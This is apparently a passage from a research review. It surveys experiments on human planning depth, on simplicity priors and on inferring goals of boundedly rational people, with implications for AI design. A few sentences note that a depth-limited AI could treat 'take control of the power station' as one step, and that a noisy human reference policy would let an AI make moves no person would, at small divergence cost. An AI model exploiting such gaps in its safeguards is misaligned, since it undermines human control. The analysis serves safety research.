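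The overall average guess is then 33.5. It would be 38 if $\tau$ were one and 30 if $\tau$ were two, so an experimenter can estimate $\tau$ from the guesses. The winning number in a group that averages 33.5 is about 22. A mathematician who sees at once that the reasoning leads to zero should therefore still pick 22 if she knows how the others play. An experimenter using the model would then infer that she reasons about four steps ahead. The measure therefore reflects both how far people can reason and how far they expect others to reason.

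*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) notes that people typically stop after one or two steps, even when they have plenty of time and something to write on, and attributes this to limits on memory and attention. People might also stop that early if they expected little reasoning from the other players. *CHBench* (2025) cites evidence that a model of human players needs no more than three steps.

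The value of 1.5 summarises many games, and the best value for a particular game can be higher or lower. *General Social Agents* notes that a modeller must choose $\tau$ before predicting behaviour in a new game. Even with $\tau$ fixed, small changes to the wording of one game turned the model's predictions from nearly uniform into sharp spikes. The number of steps can also appear to change as people play. If the first average is 33, a player who takes one step from there guesses 22, which looks like more than one step from the original starting point. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) treats such changes during play as characteristic of people, and contrasts them with language models that keep to one level.

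In another chapter, Camerer, Ho and Chong defend the search for a general model with one or two free parameters, and acknowledge that many psychologists think behaviour depends too heavily on context for such a model. A general formula may well work despite this objection, but it would still need a value of $\tau$ for each setting.

### What counts as a step

All these counts assume that the person divides the problem into the same steps as the experimenter. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, argue that people first choose a simplified version of the problem and then plan within it. They give each simplification $c$ the value

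$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|.$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the best plan according to the simplification, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan works in the real problem, and $|c|$ is the number of details included.

Suppose a person is crossing a maze and loses a point for each move. One obstacle blocks the direct route, and overlooking it would add four moves. Including it in the simplification therefore saves four points, for a penalty of one. A second obstacle is in a corner that no sensible route passes through, so including it saves nothing. The best simplification includes the first obstacle and leaves out the second.

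In the first experiment, 161 people solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles each and then rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that, under the theory, they should include. They also remembered relevant obstacles far from their path, so noticing what they passed did not fully explain the result. When people had to hover over an obstacle to see it, they hovered over the relevant ones more often and for longer. The theory remained one of the two most useful predictors in every comparison with ten alternatives, such as distance from the goal. But Ho and colleagues fixed the penalty at one unit per detail, so the results support the trade-off but do not measure the size of the penalty.

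This theory seems to require people to solve the maze before they know what to leave out. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that avoids this problem. A person starts simulating with almost nothing in mind, looks where the simulation is heading, and adds an object only when it is about to matter. The model makes useful predictions while only ever including a small share of the objects.

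People simplify plans by grouping actions as well as by leaving out objects. A traveller might plan three steps, such as driving to the airport, parking and checking in, even though the drive alone has forty turns. Correa, Ho and colleagues, in *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs*, explain such divisions as a way to reduce the work of planning. Éltető and Dayan, in *Habits of Mind*, propose that a practised sequence becomes a single jump in the search, which turns a deep problem into a shallow one. Measuring planning depth therefore has the same weakness as counting Miller's chunks, since the number of steps can stay the same while each step includes more actions.

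### From depths to settings

| Task | Estimated depth | One step is |
|---|---|---|
| Four in a row, with practice | 4–6 | A move by either player |
| Unfamiliar games | About 1 | A move by either player |
| Keramati and colleagues' two choices | A mixture of 1 and 2 | A choice |
| Gem puzzles | 1–8, as the puzzle requires | A step in the puzzle |
| Rapid finger movements | 3–4 | A movement |
| Guessing what others will do | 1.5 on average | A round of reasoning about others |

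The figure for finger movements comes from *The Planning Horizon for Movement Sequences*, which suggests that preparation fades gradually over later movements, so even this small number is not a sharp limit. Averaging the table would give a depth of about three, which would not describe any of the tasks.

An AI that has to predict people could use the separate rows. Its designers would give it a distribution of planning depths for each kind of task, adjusted for practice and available time, along with the evaluation the researchers fitted with it. For four in a row, such a distribution already exists and predicts moves well. A new task would require a new experiment. This experiment would be much harder if the person's goals were unknown, because in all the existing ones both the players and the researchers knew what counted as winning.

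A measured planning depth is much less useful as a limit on the AI's own reasoning. A program limited to five steps can still play far better than any person if it evaluates positions well enough, and a program with a perfect evaluation needs only one step. An AI can also learn to treat "take control of the power station" as a single step. To keep such a system near human ability, its designers would also have to limit how well it evaluates positions and which actions it can treat as single steps. The only human method of evaluating positions that these experiments measured in any detail consists of a few weights for patterns on a small board.

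A reference policy needs a probability for each move, and programs trained to imitate human chess players already estimate these without measuring planning depth. Van Opheusden and colleagues' model also provides them, but it would be a poor safeguard because it sometimes moves at random. If it does so 2% of the time and 20 moves are legal, every move has a probability of at least one in a thousand. An AI could then make a move that no player would consider while diverging from the model by at most ten bits.

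## Experiments on which explanations people find simple

A row of alternating black and white squares could continue in infinitely many ways, but people expect it to keep alternating. Chater and Vitányi argue in *Simplicity* that people choose the pattern that gives the shortest description of what they have seen, and that the same principle explains much of vision, language learning and scientific reasoning. If so, people have something like a simplicity prior, and experiments on what they find simple might reveal which description language it uses and how heavily it penalises length.

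Chater and Vitányi give two reasons the idea is hard to test. The length of a description depends on how the mind represents the material, and psychologists disagree about that. People might also prefer the simplest pattern they can find but fail to find the simplest one there is. When someone passes over a short description, the experimenter therefore has to work out whether it is long in that person's mental representation or never occurred to them.

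### Concepts with long formulas

In one kind of experiment, people see labelled examples of an unfamiliar concept and try to work out the rule. The psychologist Jacob Feldman reported in 2000 that the difficulty of learning a concept closely follows the length of its shortest logical formula. For objects that vary in colour and shape, "red or square" uses one connective. "Red or square but not both" becomes "(red and not square) or (square and not red)", which uses five, and people find it harder to learn.

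Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) point out in *The Logical Primitives of Thought* that neither concept is simpler in itself, since a language with a built-in word for "exactly one of these two" would describe either with a single connective. The difference in difficulty is therefore evidence that people's own language has no such word. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the length penalty, because a penalty of either half a bit or five bits per connective could produce the same order of difficulty.

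### Seeds in two flower beds

A flexible explanation can lose to a rigid one even when both start out equally probable. *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* tries to measure how strongly people apply this principle. In an online experiment, 202 people saw ten red dots and two black shapes and decided which shape the dots came from. On each trial a computer picked one of the shapes at random, then a random position in it, and scattered the ten dots around that position. The instructions compared the dots to seeds from a flower in one of two flower beds.

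In one version, one bed was a single point and the other a short line. Suppose the line's length and the distance from its middle to the point both equal one standard deviation of the seeds' scatter. If the seeds are centred halfway between the two beds, the best position on the line fits them as well as the point does. But the flower could have been anywhere on the line, and every other position fits less well. Averaged over the whole line, the seeds are only 70% as probable as they are from the point, so the odds are 1.42 to 1 in favour of the point, or half a bit. This half bit comes entirely from averaging over the possible positions on the line, not from the prior.

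The researchers used a formula that splits this penalty into four parts:

- Dimensionality counts the numbers needed to specify a position, which is none for a point and one for a line.
- The boundary penalty applies when the best position is at the end of a bed, with neighbours on only one side.
- Volume grows with the length of the bed, because a longer bed contains more distinguishable positions.
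- Robustness depends on how the bed curves near the best position, which affects how well neighbouring positions fit.

Each of four groups of about 50 people saw a pair of shapes that mainly tested one of these parts. The researchers estimated people's sensitivity to each part, relative to their sensitivity to how well the beds fitted the seeds. An ideal Bayesian has a sensitivity of one, and someone who always picks the closer bed has a sensitivity of zero. In a second experiment, 201 other people had to say which bed was closer to the centre of the seeds, so the correct sensitivity to every part was zero.

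| Part of the penalty | Which bed did the seeds come from? (ideal: 1) | Which bed is closer? (ideal: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | 4.66 ± 0.96 | 2.29 ± 0.41 |
| Boundary | 1.12 ± 0.10 | 0.89 ± 0.10 |
| Volume | 0.23 ± 0.12 | 0.19 ± 0.08 |
| Robustness | 2.21 ± 0.12 | 2.27 ± 0.15 |

People were close to the ideal on boundaries, far too sensitive to dimensionality and not sensitive enough to volume. They probably did not learn these habits during the experiment, because feedback came only after every 100 trials, and applying the ideal penalties instead of picking the closer bed would have given them only about five more correct answers in the whole session. Individuals differed a great deal, and those furthest from the ideal on dimensionality tended to make the most mistakes.

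The results for the second question are more surprising, because any penalty there is an error. Fifty neural networks trained to pick the closer bed had sensitivities near zero, while people still favoured the simpler bed. The researchers suggest that people are unsure which position on a bed is closest and unintentionally average over the possibilities. Someone who wanted to know which bed was closer would presumably not want to do this, so a designer who copied the measured preference would copy some bias too.

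In its usual form, the formula's penalty for dimensionality is $\tfrac12\log_2(N/2\pi)$ bits per free parameter, where $N$ is the number of observations. With ten seeds, this is about 0.34 bits. People weighted the penalty 4.66 times as heavily, so they acted as though a free parameter had to improve the fit by about 1.6 bits. An AI that averages correctly already applies the 0.34-bit penalty, which leaves at most about 1.2 bits per parameter to add to its prior.

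Every trial used ten seeds, so the experiment cannot show whether those 1.2 bits reflect a fixed prior penalty or an exaggerated response to flexibility. The two explanations predict different results with more data. For 1,000 seeds, the ideal penalty is 3.7 bits. People would demand 4.9 bits if they always add 1.2 bits to the ideal, but 17 bits if they always multiply it by 4.66.

One of the journal's reviewers worried that the results might be specific to the four pairs of shapes. The researchers replied that boundary and robustness vary from trial to trial, but agreed that dimensionality and volume take only two values each. The figure of 4.66 therefore depends on the contrast between a point and a line. The same reviewer doubted that sensitivity to a formula amounts to a preference for simple shapes. The reply is convincing, because people chose the simpler bed more often when the seeds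 were equally far from both, and this pattern is visible in the choices without applying any formula.

Another reviewer doubted that people could calculate such penalties on the spot, and asked whether people's sensitivity to each penalty depends on how hard it is to calculate. The researchers had suggested something similar, since dimensionality is easy to see and volume generally requires adding up every possibility. But they acknowledged in their reply that volume in this task is just the logarithm of a line's length. If that is easy to judge, difficulty does not explain why people nearly ignored volume.

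### Guessing a hidden path

In *Simplicity guides the discovery and use of compositionality*, Rubino, Dayan and Wu gave people a task that requires a search for hypotheses, unlike choosing between two visible shapes. Players moved up through a maze by choosing left, right or up at each step, and lost a life whenever they left a hidden path. In the first two experiments, each path had 32 steps, made by repeating two four-step pieces, A and B, in an order such as ABABABAB. The researchers explained this structure to the 66 people in the first experiment and gave them only 20 seconds for half of the mazes. They told the 59 people in the second experiment nothing about the pieces. The third experiment, with 60 people, used paths that had no such pieces but kept the frequency with which one move followed another about the same.

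Rubino and colleagues compared how well several measures of complexity predicted people's accuracy. One was the length of the shortest formula in a language for sequences, much like the measure that best predicted memory in Planton and colleagues' experiments. Another was a new measure, fragment simplicity, which counts the repeats and mirror images across all fragments of a sequence. After AABAB, for example, people tended to guess that A came next, because AABABA contains more repeats and mirror images than AABABB. Fragment simplicity predicted accuracy best in all three experiments. In the first, formula length was the second-best predictor, but adding it to fragment simplicity did not significantly improve the prediction.

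This is evidence against the literal claim that people look for the shortest description. Finding the shortest formula requires searching through many candidates, but a person can notice repeats without finding a formula for the whole path. The preference for simple orders of pieces was just as strong under time pressure, and people generally responded faster when they chose a simpler continuation. Planton's participants encountered the same sequence repeatedly, so they may have had time to find a formula that the maze players never found.

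The preference was also stronger than the mazes justified. In the third experiment, it neither helped nor hurt accuracy, and people relied on it less as they moved through each maze, then returned to it at the start of the next. But people whose early mazes happened to be simple showed a stronger preference later, so an experimenter who tests people after an hour of simple puzzles may measure a different prior from one who tests them on arrival.

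In the first experiment, a rise of one standard deviation in the simplicity of the order multiplied the odds of choosing a continuation by 1.67, which adds about 0.74 bits to the log odds. A designer could use this to predict how people will guess in similar mazes. But the effect does not convert into a penalty per bit of program, because the standard deviation depends on the choices these mazes offered and the count is not the length of a description in any language.

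### Three clusters where there is one

In some tasks, people give explanations with more parts than the true one. In *Bounded rationality in structured density estimation*, Teng, Wenliang and Zhang asked 21 people to watch dots appear one at a time along a line. The dots represented where rocks thrown by invisible volcanoes had landed, and their positions came from one to four bell-shaped clusters. After 10 or 70 dots, people marked each volcano's location and showed how widely and how often it threw rocks.

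They reported an average of 2.6 clusters after 10 dots and 3.2 after 70, and their answers depended little on the true number. When there was only one cluster, their counts became less accurate as they saw more dots, although their overall picture of where rocks would land became more accurate. Twenty people who saw a wider range of distributions made similar errors, and so did 36 people who saw numbers instead of dots. Half of the people in the numerical experiment saw numbers spread five times as widely, and they reported about as many clusters as the other half, roughly five times as far apart.

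Teng and colleagues explain this with a model of someone who assigns each new dot either to an existing cluster or to a new one. After $t$ dots, when there are $K$ clusters, the prior probability that the next dot starts a new one is

$$\frac{\alpha}{t+\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \alpha_0 e^{-rK}.$$

A standard model in psychology sets $r$ to zero. If $r$ is 0.69, each existing cluster halves $\alpha$, which adds about one bit to the penalty for starting another. The fitted values of $r$ were positive, so people became more reluctant to add clusters as the number grew. But they also expected each cluster to be narrow, with a standard deviation only 20% to 35% of the whole distribution's, so they needed several clusters to cover one broad hump.

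The number of clusters people report thus depends on both how strongly they penalize extra clusters and how wide they expect clusters to be, so we can't infer either from the number alone. Describing three clusters instead of one takes six more parameters. People added these without good reason here, but in the flower-bed task they were too reluctant to accept one extra parameter. A single penalty per parameter cannot explain both results if every parameter counts equally. It might explain both if a narrow cluster is a basic unit in people's language and a broad one is a compound. People may also have put little effort into counting because they believed their bonus depended on predicting where the rocks would land.

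### Machines that share people's sense of randomness

These experiments assume a measure of complexity and test whether people follow it. Another approach is to compare several languages and see which one makes the things people find simple short. Griffiths and Tenenbaum did this for coin tosses. Eight heads in a row seem less random than HHTHTHTT, although a fair coin produces either with a probability of one in 256. Griffiths and Tenenbaum, in *From Algorithmic to Subjective Randomness*, propose that people are judging how strongly a sequence $x$ suggests a random source rather than a regular one:

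$$\text{randomness}(x) = \log_2\frac{P(x \mid \text{random})}{P(x \mid \text{regular})}.$$

If a regular source produces eight heads in a row one time in eight, the sequence is 32 times as probable from that source as from a fair coin, and its randomness is −5 bits. In that case, people are right to judge it less random.

It is hard to say what a regular source would produce. One option is to give each sequence $x$ the probability $2^{-K(x)}$, where $K(x)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, but this counts patterns that people don't see. In *Subjective randomness as statistical inference*, Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues give the example of the binary digits of π, which a short program can produce but which look like coin tosses to a person. People also see patterns in real coin tosses that aren't there. They judge sequences most random when about 60% to 70% of the tosses differ from the one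 before, rather than the half expected from a fair coin.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum therefore replaced the universal machine with four weaker ones that differ in their memory. A finite-state automaton has no separate memory and detects only repeated motifs, as in HTHTHTHT. A pushdown automaton adds a stack, which it reads from the most recent item back, and can detect mirror images such as THTHHTHT. A queue automaton reads the oldest item first and can detect a block followed by its copy. A stack automaton can read any item in its stack and detects all of these patterns.

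Forty students judged whether each of 128 sequences of eight tosses came from a coin or from some regular process. Half saw each sequence all at once, and the stack automaton fitted their answers best, with a correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.69 for the finite-state automaton. The other half saw the tosses one by one, and the queue automaton fitted their answers best, with a correlation of 0.76. Adding mirror symmetry did not significantly improve the fit for this group. Griffiths and Tenenbaum conclude that working memory behaves like a queue.

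Changing only the display therefore changed which reference machine fitted best. A designer who wanted to give an AI the reference machine that best fits people would have to decide whether the AI's data count as a picture or as a stream.

The finite-state machines are also weaker than the universal machines the invariance theorem covers, so there is no limit on how much their description lengths can differ from a universal machine's. A short program can print a million binary digits of π, but a machine that only repeats motifs would need about a million bits to specify them. A description language modelled on people in this way might therefore be very bad for physics, where short laws produce complicated results. The students could presumably recognise the digits of π if they had the formula and a computer, so showing them eight tosses on a screen may reveal only the regularities they can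 spot unaided.

### Recovering logical primitives

Piantadosi and colleagues used the same reasoning for logical concepts, on a much larger scale. Their participants learned over 100 concepts by picking out the objects in a set that belonged to each one. Some concepts were simple combinations of features, such as "red or green", and others compared objects with one another, such as "has the same shape as another object in the set". *Beyond Boolean logic*, an earlier paper by Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, had shown that people can learn concepts that a simple logic of *and*, *or* and *not* cannot express.

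A logician can build every combination of features from the single connective NAND, which means "not both". A language with only NAND needs one connective to describe "not both red and square" but three for "red or square", so someone who thought in this language should learn the first concept more easily. In a language with *and*, *or* and *not*, "red or square" is the shorter description. With enough concepts, each language predicts a different set of learning curves, and researchers can look for the language whose predicted curves match people's.

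The best match was a language with a large, redundant set of connectives, rather than the minimal set a logician would choose. It also included quantifiers such as "every" and "some" for objects, but not for properties or sets of objects. This result is the most direct evidence yet about the language people use for rules. The participants were adults, so the language may include connectives they learned as children. Piantadosi and colleagues expect people to represent many natural categories, such as kinds of animals, in other ways.

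The method also estimates a probability for each primitive, meaning each basic operation in the language. If people use a primitive with a probability of one in eight, including it in a rule adds three bits to the rule's description length. These estimates depend on a model of how people learn. Suppose one rule starts 10 bits behind another and each example provides one bit of evidence for it. For a learner with perfect memory, the rule catches up after ten examples. For a learner who retains half of the evidence, it takes twenty, and an experimenter who ignored forgetting would infer that the rule had started 20 bits behind. Piantadosi and colleagues include memory decay in their model, but the accuracy of their estimates then depends on their assumptions about how people forget.

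### Taking the prior whole

A designer may not need to separate the language from the penalty. Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015), in *The Human Kernel*, studied how people extend curves and transferred the result directly to a learning algorithm. They used Gaussian processes, a family of algorithms in which a formula called the kernel specifies how closely the values of a curve at two points should agree. A common choice is

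$$k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2}.$$

If $\ell$ is one unit, this kernel assigns a correlation of 0.61 to points one unit apart and 0.01 to points three units apart. When an algorithm uses it to extend a sawtooth wave, the predictions soon drift back to the average because distant teeth have almost no effect on them, whereas a person draws more teeth. Wilson and colleagues showed people parts of curves, asked them to continue the curves, and searched for the kernel that made their guesses most probable. With that kernel, the algorithm could extend curves in ways that resembled people's guesses and that standard kernels could not match.

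The kernel represents only how probable people find each curve, so unlike a measured penalty on description length, it does not depend on the experimenter's description language. Of the experiments on simplicity, this one comes closest to measuring a human prior and building it into a machine.

It also shows how narrow such a prior can be, since a kernel for curves doesn't indicate which logical rules or physical theories are plausible. People's expectations also changed as they saw more curves from the same source. They later continued the same set of points differently, and the kernel inferred from their guesses was closer to the one that had generated the curves. A designer would have to choose between the kernel people start with and the one they have after practice.

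### Endress's objection

The psychologist Ansgar Endress thinks that formal simplicity is generally unrelated to what people find easy (*In defense of epicycles*, 2023). People notice mirror symmetry more readily than two copies of a shape side by side, although a mirror image takes an extra operation to produce. Adults can learn that certain sounds in a word repeat when the sounds are vowels but not when they are consonants, while rats do equally well with both. People also fail to learn the pattern noun, noun, verb from examples, although they can learn the same kind of pattern with animals and clothes. For both the sound and word patterns, the easy and hard versions of the rule have the same formal length, so length cannot explain why one is easy and the other nearly impossible.

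Endress also criticises Chater and Vitányi for treating the description language as unimportant because switching languages changes description lengths by at most a constant. That constant can change which of two tasks is simpler. In a language with addition but no multiplication, a program that multiplies is longer than one that adds, but in a language with both operations they are equally long. Endress argues that nobody can say which task should be easier without a full list of the operations people have.

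Endress suspects that when people do choose simpler explanations, they are choosing the ones that are easier to process. In one experiment, people classified spotted animals as belonging to one of two invented species. They chose a species less often when it could have many different numbers of spots. An ideal Bayesian would do the same, because a species that allows 100 different numbers of spots gives each number little probability. But people may also distrust such a species because 100 possibilities are hard to picture. The flower-bed results are harder to explain this way, because people could see both beds and all ten seeds.

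Much of this is an objection to choosing the language in advance. Endress accepts that researchers could instead work out the primitives from what people find easy, but adds that those who use Kolmogorov complexity rarely do so. Griffiths and Tenenbaum do roughly this with machines, and Piantadosi and colleagues do it with logical connectives. The symmetry example fits Griffiths and Tenenbaum's results, in which symmetry mattered when people saw a sequence all at once, as they see a shape, and copying mattered when they saw it item by item. Chater and Vitányi had also named mental representation as an obstacle to testing their claim, so the disagreement is partly about how much of the claim holds when the primitives are unknown.

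If researchers can reply this way, adding a primitive whenever people find something easy, some language will fit any set of results. The idea that people prefer short descriptions is therefore informative only if one language explains many results, as Piantadosi and colleagues' language does for over 100 concepts. The experiments with vowels and consonants suggest that such success will be limited to particular domains, because a language that fits both would need a repetition operation that works on vowels but not on consonants.

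### Transfer between domains, and the penalty in bits

None of these experiments tests whether a language fitted to one kind of material predicts, unchanged, what people find simple in another, and the results give little reason to expect that it would. The best-fitting machine for coin tosses changed with the display, and Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues built separate models for coin tosses, grids and patterns of dots. If an AI only has to predict what people will find natural in a particular setting, its designer could use a language fitted to that setting. For a prior over everything, the designer would have to extend one of these languages to cases that nobody has tested, and would again have to choose how.

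The flower-bed experiment comes closest to determining the length penalty. Its formula is a kind of description length, so each sensitivity is roughly the number of bits of fit that people demand for an extra bit of complexity. The sensitivities range from 0.23 for volume to 4.66 for dimensionality, a twentyfold difference within one task. The choices could mean that people have no single penalty, or that they have one but measure complexity in a language quite unlike the formula.

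The other estimates depend on units the experimenter chose. Griffiths and Tenenbaum, for example, multiply their randomness score by a free parameter before comparing it with people's answers, so a machine with longer codes and a smaller multiplier could fit equally well.

Even a settled penalty would have to be very precise to be useful for long hypotheses. The uncertainty in people's sensitivity to dimensionality is 0.96 bits of fit per bit of complexity, which hardly matters when the complexity is a third of a bit. But for two hypotheses that differ by 300 bits of complexity, the uncertainty grows to 288 bits, several times the 30 to 40 bit advantage that *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* attributes to malign hypotheses.

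## Inferring limits when the person's goals are unknown

In the experiments described so far, researchers nearly always set the goal, such as by paying for accurate forecasts or asking people to get four pieces in a row. No researcher sets the goal when a person chooses a job or a way home, so an AI watching that person has to use the same choices to infer both what they want and how well they pursue it. For example, someone who takes the longer road may like the view, or may never have noticed the shorter one.

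### Mistakes that repeat

The most common model of imperfect choice is Boltzmann rationality, which is the KL-penalty formula with a default that treats all options alike. If option $a$ is worth $R(a)$ to a person, they choose it with probability

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta R(b)}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose well. Given two routes to work, one worth 5 points and the other 4, a person with a $\beta$ of 1 takes the better route 73% of the time. With a $\beta$ of 3 they take it 95% of the time. As with the KL penalty, choices alone don't determine $\beta$, so a careless person who cares a lot about the difference looks the same as a careful person who hardly cares.

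The model treats each mistake as independent of the ones before it. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person who can walk to work by route A, worth 4 points, route B, worth 5, or route C, worth 1, and who takes A four days in a row. With a $\beta$ of 1, the chance of this is about one in 200. The model still predicts B for the fifth day with a probability of 72%, the same as for the first, because its predictions don't depend on past choices once the routes' values are given.

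An AI that doesn't know the values of the routes makes a worse error. Suppose there are two routes whose values differ by one point, and the AI starts with even odds on which is better. Each trip on A multiplies the odds in favour of A by $e$, or about 2.7, so after four trips the odds are about 55 to 1. The AI is almost certain that the person prefers A, when they may just have got used to it.

Laidlaw and Dragan's remedy is to apply the formula to whole policies instead of single choices. A policy $\pi$ specifies how a person acts in every situation, and its prior probability is

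$$P(\pi)\propto e^{\beta J(\pi)},$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the reward the person can expect from following it. People keep the same policy over time, so what they did yesterday is evidence about what they will do tomorrow. In a simplified version with two policies, one takes A nine days in ten and the other takes B nine days in ten. If B is the better route, the first policy earns 4.1 points a day and the second 4.9, which gives the first a prior probability of 31%. A single trip on A raises that to 80%. In Laidlaw and Dragan's own version, which allows any mixture of routes, four days on A lead to a 73% prediction of A for the fifth.

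The same change makes an AI more cautious in inferring what the person wants. In the simplified version, four trips on A bring the odds that A is the better route to only 2.2 to 1, because all four could come from one habit.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the idea on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution adapted to each player within a session of under three minutes, and predicted their actions nearly as well as a model trained to imitate separate recordings of human play. But the researchers had given the policy distribution the game's true reward. They expect better predictions to lead to better inferences about unknown rewards, but left that question for later work.

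### Limited search instead of noise

Boltzmann rationality also doesn't account for how hard a good option is to find. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, imagine someone in a maze who goes to an orange star when the way there is easy to see, and settles for a blue one when it isn't. A model with limited search can explain this change, but a model based only on the value of each outcome cannot, because the orange star is no farther away in the second case.

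In their model, each agent $i$ has its own distribution of inference budgets, $p(b\mid\eta_i)$. Before every action the agent draws a budget $b$, runs a search algorithm for $b$ steps, and acts on the answer it has by then. The researcher looks for the goals $\theta$ and the budget settings $\eta$ that make the recorded actions most probable:

$$\max_{\theta,\eta}\;\sum_i\sum_{(s,a)}\log\sum_b p(b\mid\eta_i)\,\pi(a\mid s;R_\theta,b).$$

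Here $a$ is the action agent $i$ took in situation $s$, and $\pi(a\mid s;R_\theta,b)$ is the probability that a search of $b$ steps would lead to it. If a search of 100 steps would produce a player's actual move 40% of the time and a search of ten steps only 10% of the time, the move favors the larger budget by a factor of four. The method uses algorithms that have a usable answer after each step, so one run up to the largest budget also gives the answers for all the smaller ones.

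Jacob and colleagues tried the model on three tasks. In the first, simulated agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps walked through mazes with five exits of different value. In the second, people described one of three colours so that a partner could pick it out, and the budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about how the partner would understand a word. The third used human chess games, and the budget was the number of positions a search program examines. For the two human tasks, the researchers fitted one distribution to each group of players or games rather than to each person.

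| What the model predicts | Inferred budget | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Next step in the maze (simulated agents) | 44% | 20%, Boltzmann |
| Colour meant, grouped by players' skill | 84.0% | 83.9%, Boltzmann |
| Colour meant, grouped by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5%, Boltzmann |
| Chess move, grouped by player's rating | 44.17% | 43.77%, another search setting |
| Chess move, grouped by opponent's rating | 44.17% | 43.84%, another search setting |
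| Chess move, grouped by time allowed | 44.15% | 43.61%, another search setting |

The gain is large in the maze, where the agents worked the way the model assumes, but tiny or absent on human data. The chess comparison is with a search program whose adjustable setting controls how much weight it gives its initial estimate of a move, not with Boltzmann rationality.

In chess, the budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per game. In the colour game, the weakest pairs appeared to use words only literally, while stronger pairs sometimes reasoned about the listener, but only in the hardest rounds. These patterns make sense, and the method did not force the budgets to follow them.

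The chess result is limited evidence about unknown goals, however, because everyone was trying to win and the researchers had trained the program to evaluate positions before they fitted any budgets. Only the maze required them to infer a full set of unknown rewards together with the limits. The method recovered the budgets almost perfectly there, and Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining prediction errors to mistakes about the rewards.

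### Goals and foresight on the road

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inferred goals and planning depth together, using recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, usually by assuming that people plan over the whole future. Kim and colleagues instead trained several planners that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps. Another network then estimated how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

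Allowing for limited foresight improved predictions on these tasks. The new method predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions, compared with 55% for the standard method, and 72% of the drivers' actions, compared with 63%. A network that imitated people without using a reward did better than both, at 69% and 79%. Allowing for limited foresight hardly changed the conclusions about what people wanted. The rewards inferred by the new and standard methods correlated at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, which is close to the agreement between two runs of the same method.

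The depth estimates are not very reliable. The researchers limited the possible values in advance to 2 to 10 steps for pedestrians and 12 to 24 for drivers, so no driver could have been assigned a depth of five. People with higher anxiety scores varied their depth less when crossing the street, but the correlation was only −0.30 and was no longer significant after controlling for task performance. Kim and colleagues also measured how much drivers changed their depth when close behind another car. Agreement between training runs on this measure was 0.17 to 0.28, where 1 would be perfect. A designer could get quite different answers for a driver's planning depth by running the same program twice.

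### Other kinds of imperfection

A person may also have a distorted picture of the world, or be slow to change their mind. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) penalises an agent for departing from default actions (the KL penalty), for departing from an unbiased model of how the world works, and for the surprise of changing its beliefs. Its method, inverse bounded rational control, estimates the weight of each penalty from behaviour. In a simulated diagnosis task, a doctor with a high penalty for changing beliefs barely responds to a run of positive tests.

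The researcher has to fix some of the model's parameters before inferring the rest. For example, they might decide what a doctor should aim for and then infer how flexibly or optimistically a particular doctor pursues it. Jarrett and colleagues call the result an "as-if" interpretation, not a description of the brain. They also allow the first coefficient to be negative, which makes the agent seek out the worst results. Their formula can therefore describe the same behavior as that of a doctor who wants patients to recover or one who wants the opposite but always fails.

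Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, asked how people infer each other's goals despite mistakes. Their simulated agent draws a search budget at random, plans as far as that allows, carries out the partial plan and plans again. It also sometimes takes an unintended step. In one puzzle, the agent wants a red gem behind two locked doors. It should collect two other keys on the way, but it uses its only key on the first door without them and can then never reach the gem.

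Alanqary and colleagues showed people sequences in which an agent made a mistake while pursuing a goal. In one sequence, most observers recognised that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door. A model that assumed limited planning made the same inference, while a Boltzmann model switched to the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach. Across 16 such sequences, the limited-planning model's judgements correlated with people's at 0.87. The researchers designed the mistakes and told observers which three goals were possible, so the experiment shows more about how people interpret mistakes than about how they make them. But it does show that observers share definite expectations about the kinds of mistakes others make.

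The economics of rational inattention also covers agents whose goals are unknown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) estimates both what an agent wants and how hard it is for the agent to gather information. The book also describes such problems as ill-posed, which in mathematics usually means that the data do not determine a single, stable answer.

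### Why behaviour cannot decide

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proves that the difficulty would remain even if the AI knew what the person would do in every situation. The paper divides a person into a reward function $R$, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and limits. A pair $(p,R)$ fits a person with policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

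Even so, any reward function can fit any person's behavior, because there is always some planner that would produce that behavior from that reward function. For example, three pairs of planner and reward function are especially easy to build for a person who takes an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it doesn't.

- The first planner ignores rewards and always produces this behaviour. The person wants nothing, so the reward is zero everywhere.
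- The second planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does, such as taking the umbrella in the rain, and 0 for anything else.
- The third planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, so the person gets the worst available result every time.

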